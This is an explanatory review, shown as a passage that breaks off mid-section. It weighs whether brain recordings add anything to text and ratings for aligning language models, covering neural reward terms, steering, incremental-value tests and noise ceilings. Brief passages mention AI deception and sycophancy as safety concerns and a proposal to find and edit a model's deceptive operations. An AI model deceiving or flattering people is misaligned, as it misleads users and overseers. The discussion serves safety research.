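# Evidence standards for claims that brain signals improve language-model alignment

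## The claim, and how brain signals reach a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes new text, one word or part of a word at a time. Alignment means getting such a program to do what people intend. Developers mostly do this by training the model on sample answers that people write, or on people's choices between two answers. Several research groups now propose adding recordings of brain activity, made with an electrode cap or a scanner while a person reads, judges or reasons. The researchers use these recordings to label, steer or train a model, and some claim that the recordings contribute something text cannot.

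A neural signal is any such recording, whatever the instrument. A decoder is a model that uses the neural signal to predict something about the person, such as satisfaction with an answer. Behavioural alignment is how closely a model's outputs match what the people concerned intend. Most experiments so far have measured something else, such as the sentiment of a text, how common its words are, reading comprehension or logic, so it matters which outcome each study reports.

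### Why record the brain at all

The proponents' case rests on the fact that what people type and click is a small part of what they think and want. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, describes human-made text as "the filtered projection of a deeper neural complexity." If B(t) is a person's brain activity over time and A(t) is the person's observable actions, then A(t) is a projection of B(t), because every voluntary action starts in the brain. A recording, B\*(t), approximates B(t). With unlimited recordings of good enough quality, one could in theory reconstruct everything anyone ever wrote, but that text already exists and costs far less. Donoso is interested in what B\*(t) contains that A(t) leaves out, such as hesitation, effort, confidence, and the alternatives a person weighed and dropped. Donoso calls it a hypothesis that recordings contain such things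 in usable form.

B(t) is almost certainly richer than A(t), but the hypothesis concerns B\*(t), which is noisy and much poorer than B(t). Researchers can also add to A(t) by asking people to rate how pleased they are out of ten, or to explain why. So they have to compare a recording with the answers they could have got by asking more questions, as well as with the one rating they collected.

Asking people more questions may not always help. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, lists cases where behaviour is a poor guide. People find moral judgements hard to label, they cannot explain how they avoid a road accident, and states such as malice and sycophancy matter because they may not match behaviour. Concealment is probably the proponents' strongest case, because a person who hides a motive will also hide it from a questionnaire. However, few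 raters have much reason to hide what they think of a chatbot's answer.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, give a different reason. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that takes away movement and speech, may know what they want but be unable to say or type it. Such users cannot rate a model's output, so even a crude brain signal would be useful. This argument does not apply to people who can press a button, and the study's ten participants were healthy.

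By 2021, before most of the experiments, people working on AI safety were discussing brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass neural signals to a computer, as a source of training data. They imagined models that would imitate a person's neural recordings as well as their words, and approval signals more detailed than a yes or no. They also wondered whether a finer rating scale would work as well. In January 2023, sixteen researchers and specialists discussed the subject for two hours at a workshop, which LessWrong user lisathiergart wrote up as *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*. The participants sorted their ideas into six clusters. One was a reward signal taken from brain-computer interfaces. Another included a plan to infer human values from a very large collection of brain recordings and insert those values into a model. The participants ranked the approaches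 that would help most as the least feasible and the slowest to arrive.

One commenter on the LessWrong post *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* did not accept that alignment needs data about human thinking, and used deception as an example. The commenter argued that researchers could define deception by its effect, the systematic inducement of false beliefs, then find the model's internal operations that produce it and change them, without checking whether the model does what a lying person's brain does. The commenter was unsure how far this argument goes, and it applies more to preventing known bad behaviour than to discovering what people want, but it is still a good reason to judge alignment from outputs.

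### What the instruments record

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It can track rapid changes in that activity, and Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 readings a second from 64 channels. It locates the activity only roughly, because skull and skin lie between the electrodes and the neurons. It mostly picks up signals from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The equipment is cheap and wearable.

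Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same electrical activity produces. It is as precise in time as EEG and locates the activity better, but it needs very sensitive magnetometers, costs much more, and is confined to the laboratory.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen, which follow neural activity indirectly. It covers the whole brain, including deep structures, while the person lies still in a scanner. The workshop write-up gives its resolution as about a millimetre and about a second. In practice its timing is less precise than that, because the blood response arrives late and lasts long enough that the responses to neighbouring words overlap. Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, had to assume a delay to match fMRI to the words of a story. One of the effects was clear when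 the response was assumed to peak at four seconds but marginal when the peak was moved to six.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) also tracks blood oxygen. It uses light, which reaches only the surface of the cortex. Donoso rates its temporal resolution as medium and its spatial resolution as low to medium. Like EEG, it is fairly simple and wearable. Implanted electrodes offer a better combination of temporal and spatial resolution than any of these methods, but they require surgery, so only patients who need it for medical reasons receive them.

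The choice of instrument limits which questions researchers can address. Several words go by each second, so researchers who want to measure a response to each word tend to use EEG or MEG. A judgment about a whole answer forms slowly enough for fMRI to track.

### What there is to change in a model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers called activations, which it computes separately for each input. It computes one layer's activations from the previous layer's using weights, which are numbers learned during training and then kept fixed.

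Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a typical method. The steering direction v is the average activation over inputs that lead to some behaviour minus the average over inputs that do not, scaled to length one. During generation, the method adds αv to the activations at one layer, at every position in the text. The size of α sets the strength of the change, and its sign sets whether the activations move along v or against it. A run with α at zero serves as a control.

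Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, more selected set of data. Preference optimisation is fine-tuning on people's judgements of a model's outputs. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the starting model.

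### Four ways in

The most direct use of a neural signal is as a preference label or a reward. Donoso calls this reinforcement learning from human brain and writes down what the language model would maximise. In shortened notation it is:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[\,r + \alpha B\,] - \beta K$$

Here E is the average over prompts and the model's answers to them, and r is the score that the ordinary reward model gives an answer. K measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, which it is meant to stay close to, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. The new term is B, a single number from brain regions that respond to value, and α is its weight (unrelated to the steering strength above). During training the model writes many answers that no one reads, so Donoso allows a second model to predict B. B would therefore often be the output of another reward model, trained on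 brain recordings instead of ratings.

The equation also shows how a brain signal could change a model without adding any information beyond the ratings. Suppose B follows the ratings, so that B = cr + d with c positive. The constant d doesn't affect how answers rank, so the reward is effectively (1 + αc)r. Maximising it is the same as running ordinary RLHF with the penalty β reduced to β/(1 + αc). The model would move further from its starting point and might well score better, but a developer could get the same result without the brain signal by lowering β.

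Donoso proposes a companion method for reasoning, in which a signal from brain regions that handle control and planning counts against a doubtful next step. Donoso tests neither method and presents both as a high-level framework.

A neural signal can also act while somebody is using the system. In Zhang and colleagues' loop, a person looks at a generated image and a decoder uses EEG to estimate the probability that the person is satisfied. If the probability is below 0.5, another model criticises the image and rewrites the prompt, and the image generator produces a new image. That model works out what to change, since the EEG indicates only whether to revise. Other designs use the live signal to reweight attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word counts when the model computes the next one.

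Brain recordings can also supply the steering direction. Andric used MEG from people listening to stories to build a set of axes, fitted a regression from a small model's activations to those axes, and used the regression weights for an axis as the direction to add. Andric describes the brain data as a coordinate system, not a training signal. The most robust axis was related to how common words are, which is very different from the values the workshop participants hoped to insert with the same technique.

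Finally, researchers can make the neural signal a training target, so that the model learns to predict it. Schwartz and Mitchell (2019), in *Understanding language-elicited EEG data by predicting it from a fine-tuned language model*, fine-tuned a model to predict the characteristic EEG responses that words evoke, with the aim of understanding the EEG. The later practice of brain-tuning aims instead to improve the model, by training it so that its activations predict neural signals better. Researchers check the fit with an encoding model, a regression that predicts the neural signal from the activations. The correlation between predicted and measured signals on held-out data is the brain-predictivity score. Researchers often divide this score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach given the noise in the measurements.

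Only the live loop requires the user to wear a headset. In the other designs, researchers record brain signals beforehand, usually from a handful of volunteers, so whatever the signals contribute to the model must also hold for users whose brains were never measured.

### Five claims of rising strength

"Brain signals improve alignment" can mean at least five things.

1. Decoding: a decoder can predict something about the person from the neural signal, better than chance.
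2. Incremental value: adding the neural signal improves a system that already has the text, the ratings and the behaviour.
3. Task gain: a model that uses the neural signal does better on some task.
4. Alignment gain: the model's behavioural alignment improves on held-out intentions, that is, on goals or preferences of a kind, or from a person, absent when the researchers built the decoder or the steering direction.
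5. Value for money: the improvement costs less than the same improvement from collecting more ratings.

Each claim requires more evidence than the one before, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. A task gain can appear without incremental value, as in the RLHF example, where the brain term only loosened the penalty.

Papers often use evidence for one of these claims to support a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues' best decoder agreed with people's own verdicts about 81% of the time, which is decent evidence of decoding. They also report that the EEG loop improves "preference alignment", and their main results show large gains. With GPT-4o's image generator, for example, the share of images that satisfied the user rose from 65% to 92%. But those results compare first drafts with revised drafts. A loop that revised every image, or revised images at random, might have produced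 much of the same gain. Participants gave their verdicts by pressing a button, and a loop that used those presses instead of EEG might also have produced much of the gain. The EEG that the decoder used ended 0.3 seconds before the press. Donoso cites the study as a successful use of EEG for aligning outputs with human preferences, and as possibly the first experimental foundation for the whole approach.

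The step from decoding to incremental value is large in language work too. Systems that turn EEG into text can write fluent sentences because a language model supplies the fluency. *EEGHyena2* (2026) reports that, excluding a first word the systems were given, every method it compared recovered fewer than 3% of the content words people had read. It recommends measuring what EEG predicts after accounting for the language model's probabilities, word frequency, word form and eye movements, which is a fair description of incremental value for reading.

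The evidence that brain data improves task performance is stronger than the evidence that it improves safety. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes work by Moussa and colleagues, who fine-tuned speech models on fMRI data and saw improvements in speech recognition and other tasks that depend on meaning. As of late 2024, the survey had identified no clear case where fine-tuning on brain data produced a benefit directly relevant to safety. It cites one attempt that used fMRI data from moral decisions, which found no benefit, perhaps because there was too little data.

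Cost has received the least attention. At the 2023 workshop, nobody joined the group meant to rank the ideas by cost, so the organisers did the ranking themselves. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* takes a first step by comparing information rates. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, and one estimate puts many other kinds of behaviour at 10 or less. Its figures for brain recordings include 0.078 bits a second for fNIRS, 1.31 for free spelling with EEG, 6.95 for decoding text with fMRI and 13.33 for speech from implanted electrodes. One EEG speller reaches 16.86, but it relies on the brain's steady response to a repeating visual stimulus, and that response is not much use for judging answers. Many of these figures count words or symbols that a person was trying to send, which a keyboard can already collect. The comparison would need the rate at which recordings provide information about preferences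 that people do not express.

Donoso argues that only the added cost of recording brain signals should count, since the rater is already being paid, and that an EEG headset adds little. That seems fair for EEG. But one of the signals Donoso most wants is the reward response of the ventral striatum, which lies below the cortex, and Donoso suggests recording it with fMRI, which is more expensive. EEG also slows data collection. Zhang and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to collect 130 judgements from each person, and someone rating images without a cap would probably get through several times as many in that time.

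## What brain signals must add to text, ratings and behaviour

Let Z be a person's intention, such as whether they want a particular answer. Let T be the text, including the prompt and the answer, R the person's ratings, A their other behaviour, such as clicks, response times and gaze, and B the neural signal. A claim that B adds incremental value to T, R and A may be about information or about working systems.

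The information claim uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of one bit, and the entropy falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. H(Z | T, R, A) is the average uncertainty about the intention that remains for someone who knows the text, the ratings and the behaviour. The neural signal contributes whatever further fall in uncertainty comes from learning B as well:

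$$I(Z; B \mid T, R, A) = H(Z \mid T, R, A) - H(Z \mid T, R, A, B)$$

The information claim is that this quantity is above zero. It always lies between zero and H(Z | T, R, A), so if the text, ratings and behaviour already settle what the person wants, even a perfect brain recording adds no information about it.

The practical claim is that a system given all four sources performs better than one given only T, R and A, when both get the same tuning, computing power and labelled examples. Neither claim implies the other. An EEG recording might contain a trace of the intention too faint for any decoder to learn from a few hundred trials, in which case the extra channels would mostly add noise. A system might also improve after training on brain data that contain nothing about Z, because the extra training task stops it from overfitting.

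Medical researchers face the same question when someone proposes a new blood test. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, compare a model that has the established predictors with one that also has the new predictor. This is a different test from measuring how well the new predictor works alone. According to *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, a review of blood markers in heart patients, a marker can predict later heart trouble strongly and reliably yet add nothing to a model that already includes the patient's age, diabetes and kidney function, because those carry the same information. Very few of the studies in the review had checked whether their marker added anything to such a model.

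### Why a decoder's accuracy does not settle it

To find out what brain signals add to ratings, compare predictions from both together with predictions from the ratings alone. Comparing a neural decoder's accuracy with that of the ratings can mislead, for a reason that *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains using language-model activations. Suppose some activations encode a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open. Few words are ambiguous in this way, so a classifier trained only on the activations will do worse than one trained only on the word, even though the activations supply exactly the information the word lacks. Their contribution can be measured by training one classifier on the baseline and another on the baseline plus the activations, then taking the difference in performance. Similarly, a neural decoder may add a lot to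 a rating despite being less accurate, or add little despite being more accurate.

The choice of target can also rule out incremental value in advance. If the target is the participant's own button press, as it was for Zhang and colleagues, then R is Z. The rating already determines the target, so the EEG can add nothing to it, however accurate the decoder is. To show more, a study needs some other measure of what the person wanted, such as what they later chose. Zhang and colleagues also had participants judge each image twice and dropped the trials where the two verdicts differed. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it removes the trials where a single rating was least reliable and a second source could have helped most.

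How much brain signals (B) can add depends on whether the target is a property of the text or of the person reading it. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) trained a decoder to pick the more positive of two film-review sentences. It was right 79.3% of the time from text alone and 82.9% with participants' EEG added. The correct answers came from an existing sentiment dataset, not from the participants, and a good enough reader could work them out from the sentences alone. The uncertainty about the target that remains once the text is known, H(Z | T), is therefore close to zero, and B can't add more than that. The gain probably reflects how far the text model, Llama-3-8B, fell short of a good reader.

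The review resolves only some of the uncertainty about whether a particular person would enjoy the film, because two people can read the same text and want different things.

Hakim, Klorfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Machines learn neuromarketing*, tested a private target of this kind. Participants watched adverts for six food products while wearing eight EEG electrodes, then filled in a standard advertising questionnaire. Next, they made 90 choices between pairs of the products and took home a product they had picked in one of them, which gave them a reason to choose honestly. Using data from 31 people, the researchers tried to tell each person's favourite product from their least favourite. The best model was 64.4% accurate with the questionnaire, 66.3% with EEG and 68.5% with both. Prediction failed for products that a person had ranked third and fourth. Hakim and colleagues also found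 that in nearly all earlier attempts to predict preferences from EEG, researchers had not checked whether EEG improved on self-reports.

This is decent evidence that EEG can add a little to a questionnaire when the target is private, but the baseline was weak. The questionnaire's best summary score correlated at only 0.3 with people's choices, and asking people to rank the six products would probably have done much better. The baseline also left out which product each advert was for. One product, a sweet, was the clear favourite on average, so EEG could have improved the predictions merely by reflecting which advert was playing.

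The missing product label matters more in another test by Hakim and colleagues, which predicted how the six adverts ranked on YouTube. Adding EEG to the questionnaire cut the error by 12.7%. But an advert's YouTube rank is the same whoever watches it, and the training data included other people's recordings of the same adverts. A model given only the advert's label could therefore have predicted every rank correctly. The test left out that label, which is its equivalent of T.

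### A rating and a decoder combined

Suppose a person either wants an answer or does not, with equal probability. The person's rating is right 80% of the time, since people misread, misclick and are polite. A neural decoder is right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of the rating's. The probability that both are right is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The probability that only the rating is right is 0.24, and the probability that only the decoder is right is 0.14.

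| | How often | Chance that the rating is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rating and decoder agree | 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.62 = 90.3% |
| Rating and decoder disagree | 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.38 = 63.2% |

In both rows the rating is more likely right than wrong, so the best guess always matches the rating. That guess is right with probability 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80, the same as without the decoder.

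The uncertainty does fall. For a yes-or-no question where one answer has probability p, the entropy is:

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With the rating alone, the uncertainty about Z is h(0.8) = 0.722 bits. With both, it is the average over the two rows of the table:

$$0.62 \times h(0.903) + 0.38 \times h(0.632) = 0.62 \times 0.459 + 0.38 \times 0.949 = 0.645$$

The decoder has contributed 0.077 bits. A second rating, also 80% accurate and independent of the first, would contribute 0.182 bits, more than twice as much. The two ratings would agree 68% of the time and would then be right 94.1% of the time. In the other 32% of cases they would disagree and leave even odds, so the average remaining uncertainty would be about 0.54 bits. The second rating would also leave accuracy at 80%, because no one could do better than chance when the ratings disagreed.

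It is generous to assume that the decoder's errors are independent of the rating's. Someone who misunderstands a question may sincerely be pleased with a bad answer, and then both the rating and the brain signal will be wrong. Suppose the rating is right 80% of the time and a decoder matches it five times in six, regardless of what the person really wants. The decoder is still right 70% of the time, because 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7, but it is only a noisy copy of the rating and adds no information. The correlation between its errors and the rating's is about 0.58. A decoder trained to predict ratings could end up like this if it learns people's systematic rating mistakes along with their preferences. If the rating and the decoder are instead never wrong together, the gain rises to 0.236 bits. In all of these cases, including independence, the best guess is still right 80% of the time,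 so accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish a useful decoder from a redundant one.

### Choosing a metric

Log loss can capture improvements that accuracy misses. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability that a system gave to the true answer, so confident mistakes increase it sharply. When the probabilities are correct, log loss equals the remaining entropy, and in the example it would fall from 0.722 to 0.645. Hewitt and colleagues show that the difference in log loss between the two classifiers estimates how much information the added source supplies that classifiers of the chosen type can use.

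The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time. If the system treated a decoder as 90% accurate when it was really 70% accurate, it would follow the decoder whenever the decoder disagreed with the other evidence. The system's accuracy would drop to 70% and its log loss would rise to 0.817, which is worse than having no decoder. Developers could easily overrate a decoder this way when samples are small and people differ widely.

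A study can also miss a real gain by using an insensitive test. Many studies report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Vickers and colleagues simulated data sets of 500 cases in which a new marker added predictive information. In one setting, a test based on the likelihood, which is closely related to log loss, detected the marker's contribution about 60% of the time. A common test for a difference in AUC, run on the same data used to fit the models, detected it less than 10% of the time. A non-significant change in AUC is therefore weak evidence that a brain signal is useless.

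A lower log loss is not enough to justify buying a headset. Cook (2018) warns in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* that a marker can improve a model's fit without changing any decision, because the improvement is small or confined to a few people. In the worked example, the decoder is useful only if the system can do something other than guess immediately when it is unsure.

The system could ask for a second rating only when the first rating and the decoder disagree, which happens for 38 of every 100 answers. In those cases the second rating is the best guess, and overall accuracy rises to 0.56 + 0.38 × 0.8 = 86.4%. A system without the decoder could use the same 38 ratings on answers picked at random, asking for a second rating and then a third if the first two disagree. Its accuracy would be about 83%. This comparison assumes that repeat ratings from the same person have independent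 errors, which often isn't true.

The system could also hold back. Suppose acting on something the person doesn't want is three times as bad as failing to act on something they do want. Cook gives the best threshold as 1/(1 + t), where t is the loss from missing a true case divided by the loss from a false alarm. Here t is one third, so the system should act only when it is at least 75% sure. With the rating alone, it is 80% sure after every favourable rating, so it acts each time. With the decoder, it acts only when the rating and the decoder's output are both favourable. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, but its total loss also falls, from 40 to 31 units per hundred decisions, counting each wanted action missed as one unit. Reporting only accuracy would therefore make the decoder look harmful.

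### New information, regularisation and access

If a fair comparison does find a gain, proponents mainly hope that it reflects new information about the person's intention that no reasonable amount of asking would reveal, such as a motive the person hides or cannot put into words.

A positive value of I(Z; B | T, R, A) doesn't establish this, because a single rating is a noisy measure. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days but don't affect each other. Controlling for recorded temperature removed the correlation between them, but controlling for people's impressions of the heat, which track temperature only roughly, left a correlation of 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to predict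 deaths independently of temperature. Larger samples make this error more likely because they make the leftover correlation easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni mention claims that brain-based predictions go beyond self-report as one example of this kind of argument.

The decoder in the worked example adds 0.077 bits, but it measures the same thing as the rating, and a second rating would have added more. The gain still supports the practical claim, because a second noisy reading is useful, but it doesn't show that brain signals contain something people can't report. One way to test that is to keep adding ratings, collected on several occasions and in several wordings, and track how much the neural signal still contributes. If its contribution shrinks towards zero, more questions would have provided the same information. If it levels off above zero, the ratings probably share some error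 that repetition doesn't remove, and the neural signal is picking up part of what they miss.

Regularisation is a different explanation, and it doesn't require the brain data to contain any information about Z. A model trained on few examples tends to learn accidental features of those examples. A second training task can limit this, because the same weights have to serve both tasks. Predicting brain activity could be that second task, but predicting gaze or some unrelated property of the text might work equally well. Researchers can check this by replacing the neural signal with other data. The benefit should shrink as the number of labelled examples grows, and ordinary tuning might provide it without any recordings. This explanation applies mainly to designs that use brain data during training. It cannot explain a gain that appears only when the system receives a new recording for each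 decision.

Access means getting the information in a rating sooner or with less effort. Harada and Oseki mostly argue for this. They want annotators only to read, while a decoder supplies the labels. For that purpose I(Z; B | T, R, A) could be zero, since the aim is to do without R. The right comparison is then between a system with brain-derived labels and one with as many ordinary ratings as the same money or effort would produce. Zhang and colleagues' decoder did best on EEG from between two seconds and one second before the button press, so it could in principle provide an image rating slightly early, but a gain of about a second seems to have little practical use.

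Some gains from brain signals come from easier access to information already in the text. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an encrypted document and its decrypted version contain the same information about the document's topic, in the standard mathematical sense, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted version. They therefore measure usable information, which depends on what a given type of model can extract. Similarly, a person who reads a film review works out some of its sentiment, and EEG may pick up a little of the result. That could help a weak text model, but developers can also get the same gain by using a stronger one.

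### Baselines from weakest to strongest

The meaning of a gain depends on the baseline the system had to beat. The baselines below are ordered from easiest to hardest, and each assumes the best text model available.

| The system with the neural signal beats... | What that shows |
|---|---|
| The model's first output, with no feedback | Something in the procedure helped, possibly just the extra attempts |
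| The same number of attempts, made without feedback | The signal helps to decide when to revise or what to keep |
| A system that predicts the intention from the text | The signal adds something that the model cannot get from the text |
| Text plus clicks, response times and gaze | The signal adds something that cheaper sensors miss |
| Text, behaviour and one rating | The signal has incremental value as defined above |
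| Text, behaviour and as many ratings as fit in the recording time | The signal is a better use of the person's time than more questions |

Zhang and colleagues' main results use the first of these baselines, although their system could revise an image up to five times. Harada and Oseki's decoder was tested against a text-only system. Their dataset also contained eye-tracking from the same readers, so they could have compared the decoder with gaze without making new recordings. Hakim and colleagues included self-reports, unlike most work on alignment, but left out the product's identity.

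How researchers train the baseline matters as much as which inputs they give it. Schuit, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Incremental value of a new risk predictor*, added a blood test to a model for predicting clots in deep veins. They compared keeping the existing model unchanged, re-estimating the weights of its predictors, and building a new model from a selection of those predictors. The estimated value of the blood test changed with the approach. Researchers testing brain signals should therefore retrain and tune the baseline on the same data, and with the same care, as the system that gets the recordings. If they add EEG to an old, fixed model and retrain only the combination, they will count any gain from retraining as a gain from EEG.

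### People who cannot speak or type

If a person cannot speak, type or press a button, ratings (R) and most behaviour (A) are unavailable. What matters then is I(Z; B | T), the information that brain signals (B) add about Z beyond the text (T), and the right comparison is with no feedback from the person. If the text gave no clue, the same 70% accurate decoder that added nothing to the accuracy of a rating would raise accuracy from 50% to 70%. It would also remove 0.119 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.077 when a rating was available.

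Assistive technology is the best near-term case for brain signals, but studies of it still need other baselines. A person who cannot speak could receive five revised drafts without wearing an EEG cap, so the comparison should include a system that revises without feedback. Many people with ALS can also move their eyes, so for them brain signals would need to outperform gaze input.

Zhang and colleagues trained their decoder on button presses, which the people they hope to help cannot make. They acknowledge that performance is still limited when the decoder isn't calibrated to the individual. A decoder for these users would have to learn from other people's brain signals, or from whatever few yes-or-no answers the user can still give.

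## Noise ceilings and what a normalised score means

Studies that compare language models with brains often report a brain-predictivity score as a percentage of a noise ceiling, and rarely measure incremental value. Dividing by the ceiling accounts for noise in the recording. A correlation of 0.20 between predicted and measured activity looks poor, but if noise would limit even a perfect model to 0.26, the score is about 77% of the ceiling. However, the percentage is only as accurate as the estimate of the ceiling, and researchers use estimation methods that measure different things.

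### From repeated measurements to a ceiling

Suppose a person reads the same set of sentences several times in a scanner. The part of each response that recurs every time is the signal, and the rest is noise. Reliability is the signal's share of the total variance across sentences:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

Here σ_s² is the variance of the signal and σ_n² is the variance of the noise. If the noise in one reading is unrelated to the noise in the next, the correlation between two readings equals ρ. Researchers can therefore estimate reliability without observing the signal on its own.

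A model that predicted the signal exactly would still miss the noise in the recording. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives this model's correlation with the recording, which is √ρ. No model can correlate better with the recording, so √ρ is the noise ceiling for a correlation.

Researchers often average the repeats to reduce noise, so they need the reliability of the average. They split the repeats into two random halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages across sentences. The result, r, is too low, because each half has only half the data. The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from work on mental tests in 1910, corrects for this:

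$$\rho_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

With ten repeats and r = 0.25, the reliability of the full average is 0.40 and the ceiling is √0.40, or 0.63. Researchers repeat this calculation over many random splits and average the results.

If a dataset has reliability ρ, k times as much data has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Applying this formula in reverse to the ten repeats gives a single reading a reliability of 0.0625 and a ceiling of 0.25. A live interface usually gets one reading of a person's reaction to an answer, so the ten-repeat ceiling of 0.63 would greatly overstate the quality of its signal.

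Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025), in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, point out that a split-half reliability looks like a correlation but is the largest share of variance that a model could explain. The ceiling for a model's correlation is therefore the square root of the reliability. In the example, the reliability is 0.40, so the ceiling is 0.63, and a model with a correlation of 0.30 has reached 47% of it. Someone who used 0.40 as the ceiling would report 75%. Their review of the literature suggests that this mistake is the most common way of reading split-half ceilings.

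The method is also less reliable when the signal is weak, because r can be negative by chance. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) sets the ceiling to zero in those cases. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that this raises the average ceiling when the signal is weak and the recording short, because it raises the negative estimates to zero but leaves in place those that are too high by chance.

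### When both measurements are noisy

A language model computes the same activations every time it reads the same text, so the noise in a brain-predictivity score comes from the brain recording. When researchers compare a neural signal with people's ratings, both are noisy. The observed correlation is then:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho_B \, \rho_R}$$

ρ_B is the reliability of the neural signal and ρ_R is the reliability of the ratings. Independent noise leaves the covariance between the two unchanged but increases both variances, so the correlation shrinks. With reliabilities of 0.25 for the neural signal and 0.64 for the ratings, the square root of the product is 0.4. A true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.20, and even a perfect relationship would appear as only 0.40.

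Researchers can also divide the observed 0.20 by 0.4 to recover the true correlation of 0.50. That helps show whether activity in some part of the brain follows satisfaction, but it does not describe how well an interface would work, because the interface has to use the noisy neural signal. The correlation between that signal and what the person really wants is 0.50 × √0.25, or 0.25. Correcting only for noise in the ratings, which affects the evaluation but not the interface, raises the figure from 0.20 to 0.25.

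A decoder can do better than any single channel because it combines many of them, so what matters is how reliable its output is. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs*, a study that predicts cerebellar activity from cortical activity, estimates this by applying its fitted model to two scanning sessions and correlating the two sets of predictions. Developers of a preference decoder could do the same with two recordings of the same person's reactions.

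The correction fails if the two measurements share noise. A drowsy participant might give low ratings and also produce an unusual EEG, which would create a correlation unrelated to the answers. Dividing by 0.4 would then magnify that correlation.

### Repeats within one person, and predictions from other people

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, played the same test story to their participants ten times and estimated the noise ceiling from the repeats. Many experiments present each text only once. In the MEG data that *Deep Recurrent Encoder* (2021) analyses, for example, 99 people read each sentence once.

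When a dataset has no repeated recordings, researchers usually use other people's recordings as the repeats. Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, correlated each participant's response to a story with the average response of the other participants. Aw and Toneva (2022), in *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment*, trained a regression to predict one participant's fMRI from another's. Their ceiling was 0.61 on their measure, and some language models scored 0.60, or 98% of it. Those models predicted a participant's brain activity about as well as another participant's brain activity did, but they may still have left much of the reproducible part of that participant's responses unexplained.

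Suppose 20% of the variance in a person's response is a reaction that everyone shares, 20% is a reproducible reaction particular to that person, and 60% is noise. Repeated measurements of that person would give a reliability of 0.40 and a ceiling of √0.40, or 0.63. The average of a very large number of other people contains only the shared part, so the ceiling from other people is √0.20, or 0.45. A model that captured the shared part perfectly and none of the person-specific part would score 100% of the ceiling from other people, but 71% of the ceiling from repeats.

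A noise ceiling estimated from other people treats anything peculiar to one person as scanner noise. This is reasonable when the goal is to learn what human brains have in common. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, groups "noise or individual differences" together as what remains once the ceiling has isolated the response to the stimulus. But an interface needs to capture personal intention, and a model could reach that ceiling without containing anything that distinguishes one user's wishes from another's.

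Using a regression instead of a plain average helps somewhat, because it can allow for a person whose brain shows a shared reaction more strongly or in a slightly different place, though it cannot recover a reaction that nobody else had.

Repeats within one person are better for this purpose but imperfect. Maier and colleagues note that the response to something new can differ from the response once it is familiar. People also change their minds. If someone wants a short answer this morning and a long one this afternoon, the two recordings will differ because the person's intention changed, but the ceiling calculation will still count that difference as noise. For intentions that last only a moment, I(Z; B | T, R, A) is a better guide than any ceiling based on repeats.

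Some studies report noise ceilings both within and between participants. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) split each participant's runs in half to get the within-participant ceiling. They compared participants with each other to get the ceiling for tests of generalisation across people.

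### How 76% of the ceiling can be a correlation of 0.20

Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, used fMRI recordings of people solving logic problems. A typical problem gave the premises "All blons are pink", "All pink things are young" and "Ken is a blon", and asked whether Ken is pink. About half the 70 problems were syllogisms like this one. The others were transitive problems, which ranked people by speed, height or another quality. The researchers kept ten of the 17 people in the public dataset. They dropped six for missing answers or below-chance accuracy, and one whose brain image they could not process properly.

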